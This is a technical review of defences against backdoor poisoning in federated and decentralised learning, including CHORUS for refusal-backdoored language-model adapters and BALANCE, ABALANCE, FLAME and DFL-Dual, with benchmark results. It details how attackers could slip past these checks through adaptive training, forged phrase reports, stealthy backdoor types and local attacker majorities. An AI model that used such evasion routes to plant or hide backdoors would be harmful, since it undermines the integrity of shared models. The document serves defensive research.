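CHORUS detected the attacker's adapter every time in all four settings, and the ASR among the attacker's neighbours was at most 2.2%. The FPR for Llama-2 was 0.1% on Alpaca and 2.6% on Dolly-15k, and for Qwen3 it was 2.8% and 4.7%. In the worst setting, CHORUS rejected about two honest adapters per round across the network, compared with 15 for AlignIns. Either test alone would have missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's adapters with Llama-2 on Alpaca.

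CHORUS can have a low false positive rate because its thresholds do not depend on how the neighbours' scores are spread. If all three adapters pass, the node keeps them all.

### What CHORUS leaves open

Both tests look for refusals. The first demonstrates a refusal and counts 18 phrases such as "I cannot", so it would not detect a backdoor that makes a model recommend a particular product or write insecure code. The second needs a phrase that recurs word for word, so it might miss an attacker who trained the model to refuse in many different ways. The team tested an attacker who knew the first test and trained against it. By round 15, the first test would have readmitted this attacker, but the second still rejected it. The team did not report results for an attacker who trained against both.

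CHORUS also assumes that most nodes in every neighbourhood are honest. The experiments with two and three attackers placed them so that no honest node had more than one attacker as a neighbour, and every receiver that checked an attacker's adapter was honest. Receivers test only four phrases, the three with the highest pooled counts and the longest one. As the procedure is described, a malicious receiver could not only cast a false vote but also report invented phrases with very high counts, pushing the real refusal off the list. Each node still reaches its own verdict in the second test, but only on the phrases it tries.

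The low FPR was measured on honest nodes that all drew on the same general collection of instructions. Real organisations may differ in ways that affect CHORUS. If a bank trained its model to decline investment questions with one standard sentence, its adapter would memorise a refusal that its neighbours had never seen. If that sentence appeared in the neighbours' test prompts, the ratio would be close to zero and they might reject an honest node. The team did not test this case.

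Training with CHORUS also took three to four times as long as training without a defence, mostly because the model has to generate text for every adapter that a node checks. The extra messages took up only 404 bytes per adapter, but nodes have to exchange them with the sender's other neighbours, to which they may have no direct link.

The second test depends on the receiver's adapter being clean. If a node has already absorbed the backdoor, the attacker's refusal will barely change the node's adapter. The node may then discard the phrase as common and harmless, or skip the test and accept the sender. This did not happen in the experiments, because the first test protected honest nodes from round 1. A network that turned on CHORUS after a backdoor had spread would not have that protection.

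## BALANCE: using a node's own model as the reference

Fang and colleagues presented BALANCE at the security conference CCS in October 2024. They designed it for decentralised learning, which has no server to compare everybody's updates. Each node compares the models it receives with the one it has just trained. CHORUS's second test uses the receiver's own adapter in a similar way, but BALANCE has no other test.

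### The acceptance rule and the averaging step

In round $t$, node $i$ accepts the freshly trained model $w_j^{t+1/2}$ of its neighbour $j$ if

$$\|w_i^{t+1/2} - w_j^{t+1/2}\| \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa\lambda(t)}\, \|w_i^{t+1/2}\|$$

The left side is the Euclidean distance between the two models. The limit on the right is a fraction of $\|w_i^{t+1/2}\|$, the norm, or length, of the node's own model. This fraction starts at γ and shrinks as λ(t) grows from round to round, at a rate set by κ. Fang and colleagues use λ(t) = t/T, where T is the planned number of rounds, with γ = 0.3 and κ = 1 on every dataset, so the fraction falls from 30% to 11% over the course of training.

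A limit on distance restricts both direction and length. At 30%, an accepted model can be at most about 17 degrees from the node's own model and must be between 70% and 130% as long. By the end of training, the angle can be at most 6 degrees and the length must be within 11% of the node's own. This is much stricter than the serverless version of FLTrust, in which a node accepted any model less than 90 degrees from its own.

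The node then averages the models it has accepted and mixes the result with its own:

$$w_i^{t+1} = \alpha\, w_i^{t+1/2} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|S_i^t|}\sum_{j\in S_i^t} w_j^{t+1/2}$$

Here $S_i^t$ is the set of accepted neighbours. With the default settings, each accepted neighbour contributes 5% of the node's next model if the node accepts all ten of its neighbours, and 25% if it accepts only two. Rejecting honest neighbours therefore gives any accepted attacker more influence, as it does with FLAME. The formula is undefined if the node rejects every neighbour, because it would divide by zero. In the version of the rule described in *Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025), such a node keeps its own model.

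One node can accept another's model while the other rejects its model, because each node sets its distance limit in proportion to the norm of its own model. Suppose two nodes' models have norms of 10 and 11 and are 3.1 apart in the first round, when the limit is 0.3 times the norm. The limits are then 3.0 and 3.3, so the second node accepts the first node's model but the first rejects the second's.

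### How the shrinking limit rejects an honest neighbour

Suppose a node's model has a norm of 10 throughout training, and an honest neighbour's model stays at a distance of 2 from it because the neighbour's data are different. With the default settings, the distance limit falls from 3.0 to about 1.1 during training, so the node accepts the neighbour's model at first but later rejects it.

| Share of training completed | Limit | Neighbour at distance 2 |
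|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | Accepted |
| 20% | 2.46 | Accepted |
| 40% | 2.01 | Accepted |
| 60% | 1.65 | Rejected |
| 80% | 1.35 | Rejected |
| 100% | 1.10 | Rejected |

The limit drops below 2 just after 40% of training, when $e^{-t/T} = 2/3$. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the node would reject its honest neighbour from about round 811, even though the neighbour's behaviour has not changed. With κ = 2, the rejections would start after 20% of training, and with κ = 0.4 they would never start. An attacker at a constant distance of 1 would pass in every round with the default settings.

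Fang and colleagues shrink the limit because they expect honest models to become more alike as training converges. How alike they become depends on the data. Suppose two honest nodes accept each other and share most of their neighbours. With α = 0.5, averaging roughly halves the gap between their models, and the next round of local training adds a new difference $u$. The gap when they compare models settles at about $2u$, since halving $2u$ and adding $u$ gives $2u$ again. It can shrink further only if $u$ does. If one node's data always pull its model towards 1s and the other's towards 7s, $u$ may stay well above zero even late in training.

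Rejection can also become permanent. If the two nodes reject each other and have no accepted neighbours in common, averaging no longer brings their models closer, and local training can push them further apart. Each node starts the next round from its own model, so the gap can keep growing. In FLAME, the gap doesn't carry over between rounds, because a rejected client starts the next round from the same global model as everyone else.

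### What BALANCE does without and what it assumes

A node running BALANCE needs no server or clean dataset, and it doesn't need to know how many of its neighbours are malicious. In UBAR, an older defence for decentralised networks, a node needs the share of malicious neighbours to calculate the fixed number of nearest models it keeps. LEARN, another older defence, requires every node to be connected to every other, and by round 2,000 its nodes exchange updates 11 times per round before they exchange models. In BALANCE, a node sends its model once per round, as in plain averaging, and also calculates one distance per neighbour.

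For BALANCE, Fang and colleagues still assume that the honest nodes would remain connected to one another if all malicious nodes and their links were removed. In a ring, where each node has two neighbours, two attackers are enough to break this assumption if they are not next to each other. A node with only malicious neighbours can at best train alone. On MNIST, nodes that trained alone had an error rate of 29%, compared with 10% for nodes that cooperated.

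BALANCE also works best if all nodes start from the same model, as they do by default. Two independently drawn random models of equal length are nearly at right angles, so the distance between them is about 1.4 times their length, far above the limit of 0.3 times. If all nodes started this way, they would reject one another in the first round. Fang and colleagues did test nodes with different starting models, but do not say how they chose them. The highest error without an attack was still only 10%, which is hard to explain unless the starting models were fairly similar.

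### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Fang and colleagues prove two theorems about how close an honest node's model gets to a good solution. The first is for strongly convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. If $F(w)$ is the loss of model $w$ on the whole network's data and $w^*$ is the best model, then after $T$ rounds

$$\mathbb{E}[F(w_i^T)] - F(w^*) \le (1-\mu\eta)^T\,\big(F(w_i^0) - F(w^*)\big) + \frac{2\eta\,\delta^2 L}{\mu} + \frac{2(1-\alpha)\,\gamma\psi\rho}{\eta\,\mu}$$

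The learning rate is η, and μ and L are the least and greatest curvature of the loss function. The variance of a node's gradients is at most δ², the length of the gradients is at most ρ, and the length of the models is at most ψ. The theorem requires η to be at most the smaller of 1/(4L) and 1/μ, and γ to be at most ρ/(Lψ(1−α)).

The first term disappears as training continues, and the second comes from training on random samples. The third is the most that accepted neighbours can add to the error, and more rounds do not reduce it. It includes the influence of honest neighbours, so it is zero when α is 1 and the node ignores everyone. Ignoring everyone adds no error because the theorem assumes IID data, which would let a node find the best model alone. The theorem therefore bounds the harm neighbours can do but does not show that they help. It also uses only the largest value of the limit,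 γ, so it would still hold if the limit never shrank.

With the default settings, the third term is too large to be informative. Since η is at most 1/(4L), the term is at least

$$\frac{8\gamma(1-\alpha)L\rho\psi}{\mu} = \frac{1.2\,L\rho\psi}{\mu}$$

If the best model also has norm at most ψ, the assumptions alone keep the error below $L\rho\psi/\mu$, whatever the nodes do. The second theorem, for non-convex losses, has the same problem, because its corresponding term is at least 1.2 times what the assumptions already guarantee. The evidence that BALANCE works therefore comes from experiments.

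Rangwala and colleagues extended the theory to non-IID data. Their error bound grows as nodes' data differ more and as the network becomes less well connected. But they assume that the honest nodes that accept each other's updates form a connected network in every round. The bound therefore doesn't cover the worst consequence of false positives, where the network splits into groups of honest nodes that no longer accept each other's updates.

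### The original experiments

Fang and colleagues tested BALANCE on artificial data for linear regression and on the real datasets MNIST, FashionMNIST, human activity recognition (HAR) and CelebA. HAR contains motion-sensor data from 30 smartphone users, each of whom is a node, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, either smiling or not. A fifth of the nodes were malicious. Each node had 15 neighbours in the HAR tests and ten in the others.

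The attackers flipped labels, replaced training data or models with random numbers, planted backdoors, or computed updates to defeat particular defences. In one adaptive attack, they used full knowledge of BALANCE and the honest nodes' models to make small, harmful changes that might pass the test. The table gives the highest error rate and ASR among honest nodes.

| Data | Error without attack, plain averaging | Error without attack, BALANCE | Error under the worst attack, plain averaging | Error under the worst attack, BALANCE | ASR, plain averaging | ASR, BALANCE |
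|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 10% | 91% | 11% | 100% | 1% |
| FashionMNIST | 16% | 16% | 90% | 17% | 100% | 2% |
| HAR | 4% | 4% | 99% | 5% | 100% | 1% |
| CelebA | 10% | 10% | 53% | 13% | 1% | 2% |

These are strong results, especially because Fang and colleagues used the same γ, κ and α throughout. None of the eight other methods did as well across all the attacks. On MNIST, UBAR's error was 14% or 15% in most tests but rose to 90% when attackers trained on random features. BALANCE also resisted two other attacks on MNIST, including Dissensus, which aims to make the nodes' models diverge. The error was 10% with BALANCE and 87% when nodes took the median of each parameter.

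BALANCE was the only method to withstand an attack by half of the nodes, and it withstood the adaptive attack even when 80% were malicious. FLAME and AlignIns cannot be expected to withstand this many attackers, because their references come from the other participants. With BALANCE, attackers can influence a node's reference only through the models that the node accepts.

The shape of the network made little difference. On MNIST, the highest error was between 10% and 12% whether nodes formed a ring, a complete network or one of several irregular graphs. It was also no higher than 12% when each node had a 20% chance of losing its connection in any round.

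The backdoor test was easier than the ASRs suggest. Malicious nodes multiplied their models by the number of nodes in the network (20 for the image datasets), which put them far outside the limit. Under plain averaging, this attack also made the model useless on ordinary images, with an error of 90% on MNIST, so it would have been easy to notice. Fang and colleagues did not test a mild backdoor like those that got past FLAME in Li and Dai's experiments.

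In the non-IID test, each MNIST node had images of only three digits. With BALANCE, the highest error of any honest node was 10% without an attack, the same as with plain averaging, and at most 14% with one. Even without an attack, the highest error was 56% with the median, 46% with Krum and 42% with UBAR. A node trained alone on three digits would have misread about 70% of the test images, so under BALANCE every honest node must have learned from nodes with other digits for much of the training. The highest error is better evidence of this than the average, because it covers the worst-off node.

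### How many honest neighbours BALANCE rejects

Fang and colleagues warn that a node will reject honest neighbours if κ is too large and may accept malicious ones if γ is too large. They do not report a false positive rate, and a search of later work found no direct measurement of it at the default settings.

BALANCE's false positive rate (FPR) can't be inferred from its low error rates. Fang and colleagues also tested a variant in which a node rejected every neighbour whose model was further from its own than the median neighbour's. With ten neighbours, this excludes about half of them in every round, so the variant's FPR was around 50% without an attack. Its highest error on MNIST without an attack was still 10%, the same as BALANCE's. BALANCE's own FPR could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 50% without visibly affecting the error in the attack-free test. With attackers present,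 the variant's error reached 18%, which Fang and colleagues attribute to its rejecting many honest models.

In another variant, the limit stayed at 30% throughout. The highest error was 14% under the adaptive attack, compared with 11% for BALANCE, and was within two percentage points of BALANCE's in every other test. Shrinking the limit therefore helped only slightly on MNIST. Fang and colleagues explain that attacks late in training do less harm. For example, when nodes used the median, an attack raised the error to 55% if it came in the first half of training and to 38% if it came in the second.

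Rangwala and colleagues come closest to measuring how often BALANCE rejects honest nodes. In their system, SketchGuard, nodes exchange short summaries of their models, then download only the models that pass BALANCE's test, so we can infer how many neighbours a node accepts from how much data it downloads. They trained image classifiers on 50 nodes, each linked to roughly 30% of the others. Without an attack, the nodes accepted every neighbour, an FPR of 0%. With 10% to 40% of nodes malicious, they downloaded 11% to 41% less, about what we would expect if they rejected the attackers and very few honest nodes.

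However, Rangwala and colleagues used γ = 2, which they call BALANCE's published default, although Fang and colleagues set it to 0.3. With γ = 2, the limit starts at twice the length of the node's own model. In the first round, a node would accept a copy of its own model with the sign of every parameter reversed. It would accept an all-zero model for the first 69% of training. Honest neighbours unsurprisingly passed this test, but that is little evidence of how they would fare with γ = 0.3, which makes the limit almost seven times tighter.

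A limit this loose also lets attackers do a lot of damage. Rangwala and colleagues had 30% of the nodes send harmful models at 95% of the permitted distance. On a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, the error was 90% with γ = 2, 57% with γ = 1 and 34% with γ = 0.5. It was 29% when the attackers' models lay just outside the limit and the nodes rejected them. Reducing γ therefore makes the attack much less harmful, but they did not report how many honest neighbours the nodes rejected at the smaller values.

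### A node with unusual data

An honest node with unusual data tends to have an unusual model, which is a poor reference for judging others. *FedSharp* (2026) and *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) both warn that non-IID data can cause a filter to misclassify honest participants as malicious. With BALANCE, a hospital with unusual patients could reject all its neighbours' models because they lie outside its distance limit. The neighbours would probably reject the hospital's model too, because the distance is the same in both directions and their models are likely to have similar lengths, which would give them similar limits.

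The hospital would then train alone, and the rest of the network would learn nothing from its patients. This is worse than under FLAME, where a rejected client still receives the new global model. Yet the average FPR would hardly reflect the loss. In a network of 20 honest nodes with ten neighbours each, the nodes make 200 decisions per round. If one node rejected all its neighbours and they all rejected it, 20 of those decisions would be wrong, an FPR of only 10%.

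Fang and colleagues report the worst node's error, which helps reveal such a case, but only if the test data include the unusual examples. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) reports BALANCE's average, worst and best accuracy across nodes because the nodes end up with different models.

A larger γ would keep the hospital in the network, but every node that used it could also accept poisoned models that are further from its own. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for decentralised networks, includes a variant called ABALANCE that instead adapts the limit to the models a node receives. ABALANCE accepts more models early in training when data are very uneven.

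### A node that has absorbed a backdoor

After the first round, a node's own model also contains whatever it has accepted from other nodes. If that includes part of a backdoor, the node will compare later models against a contaminated reference, a weakness BALANCE shares with CHORUS's second test.

Suppose a node in a ring has a model of length 10. An attacker's model is at a distance of 2 on one side, and an honest neighbour's is at a distance of 3.2 on the opposite side. In the first round the limit is 3.0, so the node accepts only the attacker's model and, with α = 0.5, moves halfway towards it. The attacker's model is now at a distance of 1 and the honest one at 4.2. The limit falls to 1.1 by the end of training, so if nothing else changed, the node would accept the attacker's model in every round and never accept the honest neighbour's.

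An attacker has less effect in a single round when the node accepts more neighbours. If the node accepts ten neighbours and two are attackers, they can move its model by at most a tenth of the limit, or 0.3 in the first round. But they can do this again every round, because the node measures each new distance from its current model. Local training on clean data may undo some of the damage, but the rule doesn't check whether it has, since a distance over all parameters gives no information about how a model behaves on inputs that contain a trigger.

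Contaminated nodes can also spread the backdoor, because their models are likely to be close enough for honest neighbours to accept. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) found that backdoors reached honest nodes in networks running BALANCE with a looser limit than the default, sometimes to a greater extent than under plain averaging.

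## FLAME and BALANCE in a benchmark of decentralised networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on a server, and Fang and colleagues tested BALANCE in a decentralised network. They used different data and attacks, so their results provide little evidence about which method works better. In August 2026, a French team published *BackDFL*, a benchmark that runs both methods in the same network alongside eleven other defences. BALANCE did much worse in the benchmark than in Fang and colleagues' experiments. FLAME had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than BALANCE in eight of twelve tests, although Nguyen and colleagues designed it for a server.

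### Twenty nodes, three of them attackers

The default network has 20 nodes with ten neighbours each. Three nodes (15%) are attackers, who poison a quarter of their data. The mixing weight α is 0.5, as in Fang and colleagues' experiments, and the non-IID tests use a Dirichlet concentration of 0.5. The team used seven datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, FEMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, HAR (motion-sensor data) and GTSRB (photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign). The main comparison covers three attacks, Neurotoxin, A3FL and IBA, on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The team left out older attacks with fixed triggers because they were generally less effective.

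Eight of the 13 defences, including FLAME, come from federated learning with a server, and in the benchmark each node runs them on the models it receives. The other five are for decentralised networks: BALANCE, its variant ABALANCE, UBAR, SCCLIP and DFL-Dual.

The nodes start from different models, which the team considers the most realistic arrangement. BALANCE's default limit would make nodes with unrelated starting models reject one another and train alone. But on evenly split CIFAR-10, even the least accurate honest node under BALANCE reached about 84% accuracy, far more than expected from training alone on a twentieth of the images. So either the starting models were fairly similar or the team used a looser limit.

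### FLAME with and without a server

The team ran Neurotoxin on HAR both with a server and without one. With a server, FLAME, Multi-Krum and the filter SPP kept the ASR between about 16% and 21%. HAR has six kinds of activity, so if the triggered examples covered all six equally, a model with no backdoor would give the attacker's label to about 17% of them. The filters may therefore have blocked the backdoor almost completely.

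Without a server, the ASR rose to nearly 100% with SPP. It was just as high with DeepSight, another filter designed for servers, but DeepSight had not stopped the backdoor on a server either. The ASR rose much less with FLAME, though the rise was greater in larger networks. A separate test on HAR varied the number of examples per training step, and the ASR was between 23.5% and 29.0% with FLAME and between 89.6% and 98.1% with plain averaging. The team does not name the attack in that test but uses Neurotoxin on HAR elsewhere. It concludes that defences that work on a server do not transfer directly to a decentralised network. That is clearly true of SPP, but FLAME kept most of its effect on this task.

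The team gives two reasons for the decline. A node sees too few models to recognise an outlier reliably, and its own model gradually absorbs the backdoor, so poisoned models start to look normal. FLAME probably also has difficulty because the nodes' models in a network already differ when a round begins, and the distances it measures include those older differences. On a server, all the models start the round from the same global model, so the distances between them come from that round's training alone.

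### Three attacks on two datasets

In the main comparison, the attack ran from round 30 to round 60. Each cell below gives the lowest accuracy and then the highest ASR among honest nodes.

| Attack | Data | FLAME | BALANCE | ABALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | CIFAR-10, IID | 84.5% / 14.8% | 84.3% / 51.2% | 83.7% / 19.6% |
| Neurotoxin | CIFAR-10, non-IID | 77.5% / 23.9% | 76.6% / 55.3% | 76.0% / 48.5% |
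| Neurotoxin | GTSRB, IID | 93.2% / 10.6% | 93.7% / 7.9% | 94.1% / 4.5% |
| Neurotoxin | GTSRB, non-IID | 93.0% / 6.4% | 89.4% / 51.1% | 92.9% / 9.5% |
| A3FL | CIFAR-10, IID | 83.8% / 40.0% | 84.0% / 49.0% | 83.7% / 46.4% |
| A3FL | CIFAR-10, non-IID | 76.2% / 43.6% | 77.0% / 50.4% | 76.8% / 48.6% |
| A3FL | GTSRB, IID | 94.4% / 4.7% | 94.1% / 45.7% | 94.2% / 4.8% |
| A3FL | GTSRB, non-IID | 93.5% / 36.4% | 86.9% / 45.7% | 93.6% / 7.4% |
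| IBA | CIFAR-10, IID | 84.8% / 87.4% | 83.5% / 72.7% | 83.3% / 90.4% |
| IBA | CIFAR-10, non-IID | 76.2% / 88.2% | 77.0% / 85.7% | 75.8% / 91.2% |
| IBA | GTSRB, IID | 93.4% / 10.0% | 94.0% / 46.5% | 93.5% / 8.2% |
| IBA | GTSRB, non-IID | 93.7% / 67.9% | 91.0% / 57.1% | 92.9% / 37.0% |

The ASR averaged 34.7% with ABALANCE, 36.2% with FLAME and 51.5% with BALANCE over the twelve tests. (The paper's text gives 34.1% for FLAME, which does not match its table.) BALANCE came eleventh of the 13 defences, slightly behind a method that only shortens long updates and rejects nobody.

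Fang and colleagues had reported ASRs of 1% or 2% for BALANCE, but they tested it against a cruder backdoor attack that was easy to reject. Although the attacks in this benchmark are stealthier, BALANCE still did well on some easier tasks. Under A3FL on FEMNIST, it blocked the backdoor from the first round, while FLAME suppressed it only after a long delay. On HAR with a short Neurotoxin attack, the ASR with BALANCE was at most 20% at the end of training.

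IBA defeated every defence on CIFAR-10. The lowest ASR any of them achieved was 67.7%, and that was with IID data, so uneven data cannot be the main cause. The team attributes this to the dataset and suggests that CIFAR-10's classes are harder to tell apart. On evenly split GTSRB, six defences, including FLAME and ABALANCE, kept IBA's ASR to 10% or less. With uneven data, only ABALANCE, SPP and UBAR kept it below 50%.

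On CIFAR-10 under IBA, FLAME and ABALANCE also had higher ASRs than clipping alone, whose ASRs were 78.5% with IID data and 84.0% with non-IID data. This may be because rejecting honest participants gives any remaining attackers more weight, which is Li and Dai's explanation for FLAME on a server.

Some of these figures depend heavily on how the nodes train. On GTSRB, the ASR with FLAME was 10.2% when nodes made one pass over their data per round, 36.4% with five passes and 47.8% with ten. The team explains that longer training makes honest updates larger and more varied. Also on GTSRB, ABALANCE's ASR was 7.4% with the default of 32 examples per training step, but 57.6% with 16, close to the 61.2% of plain averaging. The team mentions using several random seeds only in its test of different graphs, so chance may account for part of these differences.

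### How ABALANCE adapts its limit

The benchmark's own team proposed ABALANCE, so its first place needs confirmation from somebody else. Where BALANCE bases its distance limit on the length of the node's own model, ABALANCE calculates the limit from the distances to all the node's neighbours:

$$\tau^{(t)} = \frac{\min\big(\mathrm{median}_j(d_{ij}) + \sigma,\ \tau^{(t-1)}\big)}{1+\gamma\sigma\lambda(t)}$$

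Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance from node $i$'s model to neighbour $j$'s, and σ is the median absolute deviation of those distances, a measure of their spread. As in BALANCE, λ(t) increases during training, but γ now controls how fast the limit tightens instead of where it starts.

Suppose a node's model has length 10 and its ten neighbours, all honest, are at distances of 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.3, 4.5 and 4.7. BALANCE's default limit in the first round is 3.0, so the node would reject all ten. The median distance is 3.7 and σ is 0.45, so if λ starts at zero, ABALANCE's first limit is 4.15 and the node would accept seven. ABALANCE is therefore more tolerant early on when honest models differ widely, as the team intended.

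But it still rejects three honest neighbours, and it would reject about as many if all ten were closer together. By definition, about half of the distances differ from the median by more than σ. If half of these are above the median, about a quarter of the neighbours are beyond the limit. The other parts of the formula can only lower the limit, so a node with no attackers among its neighbours should reject roughly a quarter of them or more in every round. AlignIns has a similar problem, because it also accepts or rejects participants based on how they compare with the others.

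The limit can never rise again. Each round starts from the previous round's reduced limit, so if the distances stay the same and the denominator is 1.05 in each round, the limit halves in about 14 rounds. Honest models have to become more alike at least that fast, or their nodes will eventually reject one another's models. The accuracies in the table suggest that this did not happen on a large scale, but they come from runs of 100 rounds or fewer.

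### The shape of the graph

The shape of the network had a large effect on how long a backdoor survived in *BackDFL*, although Fang and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on BALANCE's error on MNIST. *BackDFL* tested Neurotoxin on HAR in six graphs: two regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours; a ring; a graph with random links; one with a few highly connected hubs; and a ring with added shortcuts. The attack ran from round 25 to round 50.

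Without a defence, the highest ASR ranged from 65.3% in a regular graph of 50 nodes with ten neighbours each to 97.8% in the ring. Neighbourhood size probably explains much of this difference, since each node in the ring has only two neighbours and each neighbour therefore has far more influence.

With BALANCE, the backdoor was still active more than 50 rounds later in four of the graphs: the one with random links, the one with hubs, the one with shortcuts, and a regular graph of 20 nodes with seven neighbours each. The nodes in the ring recovered, although the backdoor peaked highest there without a defence. An attack may therefore disappear sooner from a graph even if it hits its immediate neighbours hardest there. Only ABALANCE and UBAR suppressed the backdoor in all six graphs, within six rounds, so FLAME failed in at least one.

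The team adds that every defence fails against stealthier attacks on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, whatever the graph. For GTSRB, this contradicts the main comparison, where several defences kept IBA's ASR at 10% or less with IID data. The team tested different graphs only on HAR.

### What accuracy can reveal about rejected neighbours

*BackDFL* reports no false-positive rate (FPR) for FLAME, BALANCE or any other defence, so accuracy is the only indirect evidence of whether they reject honest participants. By contrast, the adapted AlignIns test on nodes that fine-tune a language model counted every decision about an honest neighbour.

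BALANCE's accuracy on GTSRB is the clearest sign of a problem. Its least accurate honest node classified between 93.7% and 94.1% of the images correctly with IID data, but only between 86.9% and 91.0% with non-IID data. Clipping alone, which accepts every neighbour, kept its least accurate node at 93.6% or more. BALANCE's drop could mean that it cut a node with unusual data off from its honest neighbours, but the node could also have lost accuracy by accepting poisoned models. Only a count of rejections would tell these explanations apart.

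FLAME's least accurate node stayed at 93.0% or above on non-IID GTSRB. This is only weak evidence that FLAME accepted most honest neighbours, because a defence can reject many honest participants and lose little accuracy. In Dao and colleagues' test on a server, FLAME rejected 39% of honest clients and lost only about two points of accuracy. ABALANCE's accuracy also stayed within a point of clipping's, although by the estimate above it would have rejected about a quarter or more of honest neighbours in the rounds before the attack began.

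UBAR, which keeps a fixed number of the nearest models, had the lowest accuracy on non-IID GTSRB, between 79.5% and 83.0%. Its accuracy dropped to 76% on HAR, which the team attributed to a high FPR without reporting the rate.

### When most of a node's neighbours are attackers

FLAME and AlignIns assume that attackers are a minority of the participants they compare. On a server, whether this holds depends only on who takes part in the round. In a decentralised network, attackers can be a minority overall but a majority among a particular node's neighbours.

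Take a random graph of 16 nodes with three neighbours each, the size of the network in the AlignIns test, and place four attackers in it at random. For any honest node, the three neighbours are equally likely to be any three of the other 15 nodes, four of which are attackers. The probability that at least two of the three are attackers is

$$\frac{\binom{4}{2}\binom{11}{1}+\binom{4}{3}}{\binom{15}{3}} = \frac{66+4}{455} \approx 15.4\%$$

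On average, nearly two of the 12 honest nodes therefore have more malicious neighbours than honest ones, although three quarters of the network is honest. With two attackers, the probability that a given honest node has mostly malicious neighbours is 13/455, or about 2.9%. If four attackers could choose their positions, their 12 links would be enough to give each of six honest nodes two malicious neighbours.

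Larger neighbourhoods make a local majority less likely.

| Nodes | Neighbours per node | Attackers | Honest nodes with mostly malicious neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 2 (12.5%) | 2.9% |
| 16 | 3 | 4 (25%) | 15.4% |
| 20 | 10 | 3 (15%) | 0% |
| 20 | 10 | 5 (25%) | 0% |
| 20 | 10 | 8 (40%) | 11.5% |

The third row is *BackDFL*'s default network. Three attackers can never be a majority of ten neighbours, so local majorities cannot explain why the defences failed there. The attackers' models must have passed as honest, or the honest nodes' own models had already absorbed part of the backdoor. When the team increased the number of attackers, FLAME and ABALANCE remained effective at 15% to 25% but became much less effective on GTSRB beyond 33%. Local majorities become possible in that range, but more attackers also do more damage where they are still a minority.

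A local majority of attackers affects each filter differently. A node that ran FLAME on three received models could keep two similar poisoned ones and reject the honest one. BALANCE compares each received model with the node's own, so the attackers still have to send models close to it. If they do, and the node accepts all three models, the two attackers supply a third of its next model. ABALANCE protects less against a majority because its limit depends on the median distance to the neighbours' models. If six of ten neighbours are attackers at a distance of 1 and the four honest ones are at a distance of 3, the median is 1 and σ is 0. The limit is then at most 1, so the node rejects every honest neighbour. In the first round, with λ at zero, it would also accept all six attackers.

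Sun, Liu and colleagues responded to this problem with DFL-Dual, which they presented at CVPR in 2024 in *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*. They believed they were the first to deal with malicious majorities around honest nodes when the data are also highly non-IID. Like FLAME, DFL-Dual separates the models into groups, but each node chooses the group that most resembles its own model, whatever the group's size.

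To form the groups, a node measures the Euclidean distance between every pair of models in its neighbourhood. It also creates a small set of artificial images for each model by adjusting random images until training on them would change the model in about the way its sender did. The distances between these sets roughly show how the senders' data differ. The node adds the two kinds of distance and uses the sum to measure how far each participant diverges from those it trusts. It then splits the participants into two groups by that divergence and averages only the models in the group with the higher average cosine similarity to its own.

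The node always splits the participants into two groups and discards one, so it will usually reject somebody even if everyone is honest. In an attack-free test with ten nodes, Sun and colleagues found that the models still converged as well as under plain averaging. They measured accuracy and attack success rate but not the false positive rate.

With 60% of the nodes malicious, DFL-Dual kept its ASR on CIFAR-10 below 5% under all three backdoor attacks tested. *Supplementary Material for CVPR’2024 Paper* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the hardest case, in which eight of the ten nodes are attackers and each of the two honest nodes has only the other as an honest neighbour. The ASR on CIFAR-10 again stayed below 5%, and accuracy was between 43.6% and 46.2%, compared with 50.0% when all ten nodes were honest and used plain averaging. On MNIST, the two honest nodes reached about 96%,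 slightly more than ten honest nodes did under plain averaging. A node can therefore lose most of its honest partners on MNIST with no visible fall in accuracy, so high accuracy on that dataset is poor evidence of a low FPR.

The results in *BackDFL* were less favourable, although only 15% of the nodes were attackers. On evenly split GTSRB, DFL-Dual kept the ASR at 5.5% or less under all three attacks. With non-IID data, the ASR rose to 45.6% under Neurotoxin, 79.8% under A3FL and 76.5% under IBA. *BackDFL* attributes the increase to DFL-Dual's reliance on similarity between participants, which fails when honest models differ. DFL-Dual doesn't need an honest majority, because each node chooses the group that most resembles its own model, but honest neighbours must still resemble that node more than the attackers do.
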